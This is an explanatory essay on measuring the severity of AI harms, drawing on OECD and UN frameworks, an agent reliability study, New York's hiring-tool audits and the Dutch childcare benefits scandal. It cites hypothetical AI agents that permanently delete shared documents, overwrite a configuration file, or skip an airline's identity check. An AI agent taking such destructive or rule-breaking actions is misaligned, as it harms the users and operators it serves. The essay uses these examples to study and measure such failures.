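# Measuring the severity of AI harms beyond compliance: jobs, liberty and physical safety

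## What severity is and who has to judge it

Severity is how bad a harm is for the people it affects, regardless of how likely it was. Employers, police forces and transport companies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or guide decisions about people. When a system fails, the record usually lists which law, test or procedure somebody breached. Such a record is a compliance measure, which shows whether someone met a rule but not how the failure affected people. A severity assessment covers who lost work, freedom, health or life, and how much they lost.

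A compliance log would record each of the following three invented cases as the same kind of entry, a single breach, though hardly anyone would call the outcomes equally bad. In the first, a hospital's software for screening job applications misreads a qualified nurse's foreign licence and rejects her, and nobody carries out the human review that hospital policy requires. In the second, police run a still from a shop camera through a face recognition system, which returns the wrong man. Officers arrest him without the corroborating evidence that their own procedure requires, and he spends nine days in jail before his lawyer proves he was at work. In the third, a driverless delivery van, out after dark on a permit that covers only daylight, fails to detect a woman crossing the road and kills her.

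### Harm, incident, hazard, violation and risk

Much of the official vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

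- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This includes near misses, so if the van had stopped just short of the woman, that would have been a hazard. The OECD's 2026 glossary keeps this structure but uses "failure to respect human rights" where the earlier text referred to violations.

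The third kind of harm includes the breach of certain legal obligations, so an event can qualify as an incident before anyone has shown that a person lost anything. But a breach doesn't always hurt someone. For example, the van could drive home after dark along an empty road and hurt nobody. Harm can also occur without any error by the machine or its operators. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) drew on more than 200 reported incidents and found some such cases, in which placing a system in a particular setting was harmful in itself.

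*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies a stricter test of cause. It defines AI harm by four elements: an entity, such as a person or a company; a harm that happened (a harm event) or had a reasonable probability of happening (a harm issue); an AI system; and a direct link between that system's behaviour and the harm. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must be one that would not have occurred without the AI, or if the AI had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase do not count a 2017 crash in Delhi, in which a driverless metro train hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. They do count the death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, because the model in a self-driving Uber was late to recognise her. Under the same test, the false match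 did not cause the jailed man's nine days in jail if officers would have arrested him anyway on a witness's word.

Both definitions help to settle whether harm occurred, but not how bad it was. CSET's annotators count any injury as tangible harm, even scraped skin, and Hoffmann and Frase left severity and spread to later work. Perset and Aranda define a "serious" incident, which covers a death, serious damage to health or a serious violation of human rights, but they leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. The version of the EU AI Act that they reproduce, which the European Parliament adopted in March 2024, puts a death and an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations in the same class, without requiring the infringement to be serious. If the hospital's software had unlawfully discriminated against the nurse, her rejection and the pedestrian's death could carry the same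 label.

Perset and Aranda treat risk as a function of the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences, and the EU Act combines the same two quantities. A terrible outcome can therefore have a low risk figure if it seldom happens. The pedestrian's death is equally bad whether the van's failure was a one-in-ten-million event or happened every night.

### Scale, scope and irremediability

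Human rights practice defines severity in a way that fits harms to jobs, liberty and physical safety. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) as a standard of conduct for companies. The principles create no new legal obligations, and the responsibility they describe exists "over and above compliance" with national law. They define severity by scale, scope and irremediable character. An official commentary, the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), explains these terms. Scale is the gravity of the harm. Scope is the number of people it affects, now or later. Irremediability is any limit on the ability to restore those people to a position at least as good as the one they had before, and money counts only to the extent that it can restore them. The OECD (2026) adopted all three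 components in its due diligence guidance for companies that build or use AI.

| Case | Scale | Scope | Irremediability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected nurse | Loss of one chance of work; graver if she has no other income | One applicant | Low while the post is open, higher once someone else fills it |
| Jailed man | Nine days without liberty, and whatever happened to him in jail | One detainee, plus anyone who depends on him | Partial: the police can clear his name and the city can repay his wages, but nobody can return the days |
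| Dead pedestrian | Loss of life | One person, plus her family | Complete |

One component is enough to make a harm severe. The van killed one person, so the scope was very small, but the harm is severe on the other two components. In the nurse's case, scope could make the harm severe. As a single incident it affects one applicant, but if the software misreads every licence from her country, the hospital may have turned away hundreds of people. The United Nations guide lists systematic discrimination among gross human rights abuses, alongside arbitrary and prolonged detention. A fault that looks minor in one file can therefore become grave across a whole deployment, meaning one AI system used for one purpose on one population.

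Principles written for companies do not govern the police force, because it is an arm of the state and human rights treaties bind states directly. The three components still describe its harm equally well. However, the United Nations principles offer no way to add scale to scope, and they treat severity as relative to the other harms that the same company has identified. A company can therefore use them to rank its own problems, but not to derive a score that another company or a regulator could compare with their own.

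### Why the most severe harms come first

Ordinary risk management treats both probability and severity as primary factors, so it can rank a rare disaster below a common nuisance. Under the UN's Principle 24, by contrast, a company that cannot address every harm at once starts with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. The UN guide adds that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority. The company must still address the other harms afterwards.

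The argument depends on whether a harm can still be remedied after a delay. If the hospital takes a month to fix its licence check, it can still find the people it rejected and reconsider them, although this gets harder with time. The guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers who, after a long delay, have moved away to look for other jobs and are harder to reinstate. If the van's operator takes a month to fix detection at night, and the failure happens in that month, nothing it does later helps the woman. The guide also separates risks to people from risks to the company. This matters here because a company can spread the cost of a rare disaster over thousands of uneventful trips, while a pedestrian who is hit can't offset the harm that way.

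Companies still have to consider probability when they rank harms. A company that spent its whole safety budget on preventing one-in-a-billion deaths, while a known fault put thousands of people out of work, would have its priorities wrong. The word "alone" in the UN rule leaves some room for probability, and the OECD guidance leaves more, because it bases the significance of a harm on both likelihood and severity. Where one system presents an unlikely grave harm and a likely mild one, the OECD expects the company to monitor both and to have processes ready for whichever it considers most significant at the time. That is workable, but it leaves the ranking to the company, which has the most to gain from a low estimate of likelihood. The UN rule looks like the better default while failure rates are guesswork, though its advantage shrinks as real failure data accumulate.

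### Who judges, and how precisely

The nine days in jail look different depending on who has to act on them.

Before launch, the deployer, in this case the police force, judges severity, and nobody has yet been harmed. The OECD advises organisations to set thresholds in advance for low, medium and high severity and likelihood, and to use them to trigger closer examination. For that purpose, the force only needs to know that a false match can put an innocent person in jail, whether for nine days or thirty, which is enough to cross any sensible threshold. The danger at this stage is that the deployer overlooks a harm or prefers not to see it. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, point out that developers and deployers have little incentive to admit problems publicly where no law requires it. Principle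 18 of the United Nations principles calls for consulting the people a project may affect, or credible independent experts where direct consultation is impossible. The people affected often know facts that determine the scale of the harm. A hospital, for example, cannot tell from an application form whether the nurse has savings or is about to lose her visa.

A regulator with few inspectors and many deployments to oversee has to decide which deployments to prioritize. For example, it may have to rank face recognition that leads to a handful of people being jailed each year against screening software that wrongly rejects thousands of job applicants. Rough figures are often enough, since an error of a fifth in either count may not change the ranking. But the figures must mean the same thing in policing as in hiring, and they must not omit a whole group of victims. For mandatory reporting, the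 regulator only needs to know whether an incident was serious.

Courts work at the opposite extreme. A judge who awards damages to the jailed man has only one claimant, so she doesn't need to decide whether his detention was worse than the nurse's rejection. But she must name a sum, which requires evidence of his days in custody, his lost shifts and any job he lost as a result. The award is a poor measure of severity for others to use, because it also reflects what the law allows. A statutory cap can keep it below the loss, and punitive damages can raise it above. A large award to the pedestrian's family also does not make her death any more remediable.

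Researchers who rate incidents from news reports need consistency above all: two people reading the same file should reach the same rating. Abercrombie and colleagues tested for this while developing their classification of harms. Their working group made more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents and computed Krippendorff's alpha for each, a measure of agreement equal to 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance). An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement also depends on the kind of harm. Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators identified death most consistently and disagreed more often about harms that nobody can observe directly. One disputed case involved a Scottish football club whose automatic camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, which some readers would consider an inconvenience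 and others emotional distress. A broad category that raters apply consistently is more useful to a researcher than a narrow one they dispute, though raters can still agree on a wrong rating if the news report they all read left something out.

### The order of the work

These judges can share most of the groundwork if they do it in the right order. An assessor first establishes the harm, which for the jailed man means showing that he was innocent, that the police held him, and that he would have stayed free without the false match. Showing the last of these requires a comparison with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the system or without its error.

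The assessor then measures the harm in its own unit: days for detention, months or earnings for lost work, and years of healthy life lost for death and injury. The measurement has to come before the rating, because a rating discards information. If two assessors both write "high", nobody can tell afterwards whether one meant nine days of detention and the other nine months.

Rating places the measured harm on a numbered scale, so a regulator or researcher can handle many cases quickly. Weighing it against other kinds of harm is a separate and more contested step, because someone has to decide how many lost jobs, if any, equal a year in prison or a death. The last step, scaling up to the deployment, estimates expected harm from the number of uses and the error rate. Any mistake in the earlier steps grows with every use of the system.

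## Why counting broken rules understates harm

Counting breaches is far quicker than establishing, measuring and rating harm, and an organisation usually has the records already. But the count leaves out most of the differences between the cases of the rejected nurse, the jailed man and the dead pedestrian.

Every trip the van made after dark breached its permit, so a pass-or-fail score would be the same for the night it killed a woman as for the nights it returned without trouble. In the nurse's case, the rule concerns procedure, so a reviewer who spent five seconds on her file and clicked "confirm" would have satisfied the hospital's policy. She would still have lost her job, but there would be no breach in the log.

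Counting broken rules also misses harms that the rules do not cover. A permit that sets hours of operation does not establish whether the van can recognise a pedestrian, and a police rule on corroborating face matches does not protect someone flagged by a different kind of software. Even where a rule applies, the count is often of systems instead of people. If the hospital's software misreads every licence from one country, it counts as one non-compliant system whether it turned away one nurse or four hundred, and a fixed fine would be the same in either case. A few laws do attach duties to outcomes, such as the EU AI Act with its test for serious incidents, but many of the duties on employers and operators concern paperwork and process.

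Companies may also adapt to whatever a regulator counts. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that compliance can rise while harm moves elsewhere or out of sight. For example, a developer might split a high-risk system into modules or rebrand it to escape a legal threshold without making it any safer. Paz bases this argument on complex systems theory rather than data, so it is a hypothesis, but a plausible one wherever companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them.

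### Scoring breaches and harm separately

One remedy is to keep two scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions such as issuing refunds or editing files. It illustrates the need with two file-management agents that get the same accuracy score because each completes 80% of its tasks. One agent's failures are all misnamed folders. The other permanently deletes shared documents twice and once overwrites a configuration file that engineers need hours to rebuild.

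Their compliance score, S_comp, is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a set of constraints:

S_comp = tasks without a violation ÷ all tasks

The harm score, S_harm, covers only the remaining tasks and weights each by the severity of its worst violation: 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high.

S_harm = 1 − average weight across the tasks with a violation

A higher S_harm therefore means milder violations. The safety score combines the two by multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity, which is the same structure as the usual definition of risk:

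Safety = 1 − (1 − S_comp) × (1 − S_harm)

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used its 26 airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. Each model attempted every task five times. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model older than most of those it graded, read the transcripts, looked for violations and rated errors from 0 to 10. Ratings from 1.5 to 5.5 counted as low severity, those above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, and anything higher as high.

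The newest and most capable models broke far fewer constraints than the older ones. Violations were mostly of low or moderate severity, and high-severity ones were rare. On the airline tasks, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

That last finding deserves some caution. Each model made 130 attempts, five at each of 26 tasks, so a disaster that happens once in a thousand attempts would have only about a 12% chance of appearing, even if the attempts were independent. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model acting as judge has its own reliability problems. Because the customers were simulated, the severity ratings are estimates of the harm a mistake would cause and can't be checked against real losses.

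### Why safety stays out of the average

The study covers four dimensions: consistency (whether the agent gives the same result each time), robustness (whether it copes with rewording and technical faults), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its success) and safety. The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the violations that matter most are rare, and an average would hide them. They treat safety as a hard constraint and judge any drop in it separately.

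Averaging safety with other scores can hide rare catastrophes. In the paper's example, an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, so its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other dimensions, including safety would raise its average from 0.80 to about 0.85.

Scoring safety separately from the average doesn't fully solve the problem, because a safety score of 0.99 still looks reassuring by itself. Anyone who uses the score also needs to see the number of high-severity violations.

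### Two agents, 100 tasks

Suppose two agents each handle 100 tasks. Agent A breaks a constraint in ten of them, always at low severity, and Agent B in three, always at high severity.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a violation | 10, all low | 3, all high |
| S_comp | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| S_harm | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 | 1 − 1.0 = 0 |
| Safety | 1 − 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.975 | 1 − 0.03 × 1.0 = 0.97 |

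A buyer who looks only at compliance would pick B, which does clearly better on that score. A does slightly better on safety, but this result depends on the weights. If the weight for low-severity violations were above 0.30 instead of 0.25, B would do better on both scores. Under the current weights, four low-severity violations are as bad as one high-severity violation, so thirteen misnamed folders count for more than three wiped databases, which I doubt many office managers would accept.

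The scale also has a maximum weight of 1.0, which goes to failures such as an irreversible deletion, so an agent that got somebody killed could score no worse than that. It is unclear how the scale ranks data leaks. Rabanser and colleagues name unauthorised data exposure as a high-severity violation, which would give a leak the same weight as a death. But they instruct the judge to rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8, which converts to medium severity, so two leaks would equal one death. Neither reading helps much in comparing the jailed man with the dead pedestrian. Rabanser and colleagues built the scale for office and customer-service agents, whose simulated tasks, such as booking flights, can't cause deaths.

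S_harm shares two other weaknesses with ordinary breach counts. Each task takes the weight of its worst violation, so an agent that exposes one passenger's record in a single task gets the same score as one that exposes 100,000. S_harm also covers only tasks with a violation, so an agent that follows every constraint and still hurts someone keeps a perfect safety score.

### What New York's hiring law measures

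New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* shows the same problems in practice. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

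The audit is based on one calculation, the impact ratio. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. In an example from the city's rules, the tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Under the "four-fifths rule", a long-standing rule of thumb, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

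This ratio measures outcomes, which is more than many compliance rules require. But it compares groups and leaves out what happened to individuals. In the city's example, 1,330 of the 2,584 applicants in the race and ethnicity figures did not move forward. The required calculations do not cover how many of them were qualified, how many found other work, or how long they went without pay. A tool that wrongly rejected half the qualified applicants in every group would have a perfect ratio of 1.0. The ratio would also be the same whether the tool screened 100 applicants or 100,000.

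Such an audit could easily miss the nurse's case. Suppose she comes from an Asian country and is one of ten Asian applicants, out of the 616 in the city's example, who lost their chance because the software misread their licences. The fault would lower the ratio for Asian applicants from 0.98 to 0.95, and nobody would investigate a ratio of 0.95. The law also does not require figures for nationality, age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

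For scoring tools, the median is a poor substitute for the actual cut-off for getting an interview. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, two groups could score above the median at the same rate while one of them gets almost no interviews.

The law also excludes some tools entirely. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as a written test can therefore avoid the audit, which is the kind of adaptation Paz has in mind. Software that searches a bank of CVs and invites people to apply is also excluded, because those people are not yet candidates, and anyone it doesn't invite has no rejection to complain about.

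An employer can publish a poor audit result, such as a ratio of 0.5, and still comply fully with Local Law 144. In its 2023 guidance, the city told employers that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and rejected candidates keep their right to sue.

### Fines that follow days and notices

The law sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so an employer that uses an unaudited tool for 30 days in a row faces at most $44,000 for the missing audit, whether the tool screened 50 people or 50,000.

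Penalties for missing notices can grow with the number of candidates the employer failed to notify, since each failure is a separate violation. But a candidate who got the job counts as much as one whom the tool wrongly turned away.

Standard fines can be only loosely related to harm. In 2022, the department proposed a standard fine of $375 for a first violation of the hiring-tool rules, the same as for a cinema that fails to provide captions. The proposed fine for a restaurant that kept or sold foie gras was $1,500.

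### What researchers and auditors found

Finding out how many employers comply has proved hard. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), searched employers' websites for the required documents and found few. They could not call the missing documents violations, because employers have so much freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. A missing audit may mean that an employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or has decided its tool doesn't count. The researchers call this "null compliance".

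*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a wider search, which took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports from July 2023 to early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that over 98% of them use software to track applicants, which often includes automated screening.

Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. In Wright and colleagues' smaller collection, 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. The two results are closer than they look, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one below 0.8 is enough to put it in the 53%. A reader who saw only one of these percentages could form either a bleak or a cheerful view of the same kind of evidence.

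The data behind the ratios were often weak. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if every unidentified applicant belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unidentified)

highest rate = (selected + unidentified) ÷ (applicants + unidentified)

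The city's own example has 250 unidentified applicants. For the 390 Black applicants, these formulas turn the reported ratio of 0.84 into a range from 0.51 to 1.27. On this test, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The test is deliberately extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. Assuming instead that they resembled the known applicants lowered the figure to 28%.

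Some audits had little connection with real candidates. The law lets auditors use test data when real data are too scarce, and 16% of the reports did so. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Other audits pooled data from several employers, often without showing how much came from the employer that published the result. An employer could satisfy the law with an audit that included almost no data on its own applicants.

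Enforcement was weak too. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's hotline misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools, so they never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 published bias audits, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list incomplete documentation and limited proactive enforcement as weaknesses. Their firm conducts bias audits for employers, so it stands to gain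 from stricter enforcement.

The gap between one problem and 17 shows a serious failure of supervision, but both numbers count only breaches. Neither measures how many people lost a job they should have had. A department that caught all 17 would know more about employers' paperwork but still wouldn't know what happened to the nurse.

The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. In November, WilmerHale, another law firm, predicted more aggressive enforcement by the department, which has a new commissioner and more staff, in a note to clients titled *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). That forecast covers all of the department's work, which extends well beyond hiring software. The city is still building its strategy for regulating AI at work,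 according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

### The case for counting breaches anyway

A count of breaches can also overstate harm. In 86% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose it. A strict inspector might record a breach for nearly all of these audits, but the missing dates probably didn't prevent any applicant from getting a job. Agent A's ten violations affect its compliance score in the same way. The count is therefore a poor guide to harm in general, and it understates harm mainly where a few breaches are grave, where one breach affects many people, or where the harm breaks no rule.

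The great advantage of counting broken rules is that it can be done before anyone is hurt. An inspector can check a van's permit before it leaves the depot, but can assess the severity of a pedestrian's death only after it happens. Waiting for outcomes is cruel, and for rare disasters it is also impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to log that many hours. Regulators therefore can't certify a new aircraft by counting crashes, and they rely on rules about how engineers design and test it.

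A harmless breach can also expose a dangerous habit. In an example from the same paper, an airline's agent skips the identity check because a caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so nobody is harmed, but anyone who guessed or stole a reference could get into an account the same way. A measure that recorded only actual harm would miss this breach, and the airline wouldn't learn about the weakness until a customer was harmed.

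Disclosure rules also help people investigate harm, which critics of Local Law 144 tend to overlook. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate how far missing data might distort the ratios only because the law had required employers to publish them. An assessor can also use breaches to decide where to look for harm. If a hospital has screened nurses for six months with an unaudited tool, the breach itself may have hurt nobody, but it is a good reason to check the files of the nurses the tool rejected.

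## Finding out who was harmed, how many, and compared with what

Checking those files would show which nurses the tool rejected, but not which of them the hospital would have turned down anyway. It would also miss people outside the files, such as the children who depend on a rejected nurse's wages. An assessor can fill both gaps in six steps:

1. List every group the system could have affected, including people who never used it.
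2. Count the people in each group, and note whether the figure is a full count, a sample or a list of people who came forward.
3. Trace the system's part in the outcome, from its output through each human decision to the harm.
4. Choose a counterfactual and estimate what would have happened under it.
5. Fix a time horizon, such as one year or five, and apply it to everyone.
6. Record what remains unknown, with a range where possible, instead of entering zero.

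To find out who was harmed, it is safer to start from the outcome and ask who lost something, and who depended on them, than to start from a list of users. The users of the face recognition system were police officers, and the man who went to jail had never touched it. Studies differ on how often the people harmed are users. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, reviewed 499 publicly reported incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video, and found that most harmed people who had not interacted with the system, such as the subjects of faked videos. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents, by Velázquez and colleagues, covered AI more broadly and found that in the vast majority, the person harmed was the one using the system.

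For the third step, Hoffmann uses "chain of harm" to mean the series of events between a system's deployment and the outcome. In the jailed man's case, the chain includes the false match, the officers' failure to look for corroboration, the arrest, and each day nobody checked his alibi. Either better software or officers who followed their own procedure would have kept him free, so blaming one doesn't excuse the other.

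### Choosing the counterfactual

The basic calculation is short:

excess cases = people exposed × (observed rate of harm − rate under the counterfactual)

Suppose a hospital's hiring software misread the licences of 400 qualified nurses and rejected them all. The hospital normally hires one qualified applicant in ten, so without the error it would have hired about 40 of them. The error therefore deprived about 40 nurses of a job and the other 360 or so of fair consideration. An assessor who reported 400 lost jobs would wrongly include about 360 nurses whom the hospital would have rejected anyway.

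The answer changes if we compare the software with the recruiters it replaced. If they used to misread half of all foreign licences, they would have hired only about 20 of the 400, and the switch to software led to 20 fewer hires, not 40. Both figures are correct. The figure of 40 suits a nurse who wants redress for the error, and the figure of 20 suits a hospital deciding whether to keep the software. A report that gives either figure without naming the comparison can mislead readers.

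The time horizon matters almost as much. One month after losing a job, a nurse who will soon find another looks the same as one who will still be out of work in three years. A longer horizon distinguishes them, but it also gives other causes, such as illness or a recession, time to affect the outcome, which makes the counterfactual harder to estimate.

### Where the data come from

| Source | What it covers well | Typical bias |
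|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Harm that people noticed | Leaves out anyone who doesn't know that software was involved |
| Appeals | Decisions that somebody contested | Favours people with time, advice or a strong case, so the share overturned is not the error rate |
| Court files | Evidence and a judge's reasons | Contain only what somebody put before the judge |
| Audits | Records that an auditor examined | Depend on how the auditor chose the sample and what the organisation kept |
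| Press reports | Sudden, visible or topical events | Leave out slow, private and repetitive harm |

None of these gives the number of people harmed unless we know what share of cases it captures. The best remedy is to review a random sample of past decisions. If reviewers find 20 wrong decisions in a sample of 500, the error rate is about 4%. For a system that made 50,000 decisions, that means about 2,000 were wrong, with a 95% range of roughly 1,300 to 3,000. If the same system had produced only 60 complaints, an assessor who treated those as the total would have missed almost everyone affected.

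### What the AI Incident Database collects

Outside researchers can rarely draw such a sample, so many rely on the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened in November 2020 and had gathered more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. People submit reports, mostly news stories, which editors review by hand and file under numbered incidents. Hoffmann points out that one number may cover a single event or a journalist's account of many related ones. A scandal with tens of thousands of victims can therefore take up one row, the same as a football camera that follows a bald head instead of the ball.

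An event reaches the database only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI, interests a journalist and submits the story. A pedestrian's death under a driverless van will probably meet all four conditions. Nobody is likely to notice that the nurse was rejected because of a misread licence, since the hospital's letter won't mention it. Hoffmann finds that the database over-represents events that grab attention or fit current debates. Li and colleagues add that people who use AI at work without permission tend to hide it. The database also defines an incident as a single event, which leaves out harm that builds up over months or years.

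*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) breaks down the incidents by domain. It uses an export dated 10 June 2026 from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which classifies the database's reports.

| Domain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
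| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |
| Total | 1,498 | 100% |

The tracker can understate how often AI deprives people of income, because it puts each incident in only one domain, and the domains describe kinds of risk, not kinds of loss. A benefits algorithm that singles out immigrants may be classified under discrimination, and a faulty hiring tool under system failures, even though the victims lost income in both cases. A language model sorts the incidents and rates their severity. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes the tool as a proof of concept and advises treating its patterns as illustrative until further checks.

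Sorting can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues coded their 499 incidents by hand, according to the harm people suffered, and found one case of job loss and one of lost benefits, compared with 108 of impersonation or identity theft. They recorded at most two harms per incident, which may have hidden a few more cases. Their sample also has the same gaps, because they drew it from the same database and a similar one.

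Unequal reporting can reverse a ranking. Suppose the press picks up one in two deepfake frauds but only one in 200 wrongful rejections by hiring software. Then 500 reports of fraud represent 1,000 cases, while 20 reports of rejection represent 4,000. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, but a lost job faces such higher hurdles to being reported than a fake video of a politician that the figure of 24 probably reflects how cases were collected more than how often the harm occurs. The known cases are useful to study, but their number is not a good estimate of how common such harm is.

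### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: model, law and officials

Harm can be hard to attribute and count even with a government's full records, as one of the best-documented cases of livelihood harm shows. The Dutch tax office paid parents a benefit towards registered childcare and reclaimed any overpayment. For years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

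Most of that damage came from rules and from the way officials applied them. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study of the victims by Statistics Netherlands (CBS), describes the main practices. Under an "all-or-nothing" approach, a missing signature or a partly unpaid parental contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit. Officials also checked parents in groups, which exposed innocent ones to intensive scrutiny. They refused suitable payment plans to parents they judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence.

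Politicians had pushed for this severity. *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), by the independent Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen, chaired by Mariëtte Hamer, traces it to the 2005 benefit scheme and to two anti-fraud laws that took effect in 2013 and 2014. The 2005 scheme made parents responsible for information that childcare organisations had previously supplied. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry also blamed MPs for passing bad laws, and MPs and journalists for encouraging one another to demand tougher policy.

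From 2013 the tax office used an algorithm to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with high scores. The algorithm disproportionately selected people from ethnic minorities with a second nationality. It influenced who was checked but did not set how much they were billed. The trouble began around 2004, so the algorithm can't have caused the early cases.

Two counterfactuals help separate these causes. If the tax office had kept its rules but picked applications at random, families would still have faced ruin over missing signatures, though perhaps fewer families if the model was good at finding paperwork errors, and the victims would have been spread more evenly across the population. If it had kept the model but reclaimed only the amount overpaid, minorities would still have faced unfair scrutiny, but a high score would seldom have led to a crushing debt. The rules therefore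 explain most of the severity, and the model helps explain who the victims were.

How much the model explains is harder to establish. After allowing for about thirty other characteristics, CBS found that applicants of Turkish origin were nine times as likely to become victims as those of Dutch origin, and applicants of Moroccan origin more than six times as likely. Both figures appear in a letter to the minister, Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2022). They measure the effect of the whole process, including officials' own suspicions, so blaming the model for the entire ninefold gap would overlook those officials' responsibility. In 2020 the tax office admitted that it had given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality (DutchNews.nl, 2020).

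### How the count of victims grew

The government at first expected several thousand victims. By the end of September 2021 more than 47,000 parents had come forward, according to NL Times (2021), and the number later passed 68,000. These figures count applicants, of whom the recovery agency had recognised just over 25,000 as victims by July 2022. In the end 44,000 people received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

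The count rose because parents now had a strong reason to come forward, not because the harm itself had grown in the same way. In December 2020 the cabinet decided to pay €30,000 to every parent who had lost at least €1,500 through a wrongful stop or clawback between 2005 and 2019. Before that, a parent whom the state had called a fraudster had little reason to come forward.

The final figure of 44,000 may be too high. Seven people close to the operation told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of those parents were not victims. The agency had accepted them because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefit without sending a letter, which denied them the chance to respond. Records of the letters existed, and the Government Audit Service confirmed this year that the records were accurate, but the same sources said the responsible state secretaries had blocked their use. The ministry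 replied that nobody could reach a well-founded number without reassessing every file. Because a recorded letter shows only that a parent had a chance to respond, and not that the bill that followed was fair, an assessor would do better to report a range from below 24,000 to 44,000 than to choose either end. Even the top of that range counts only parents who applied, not their partners or children.

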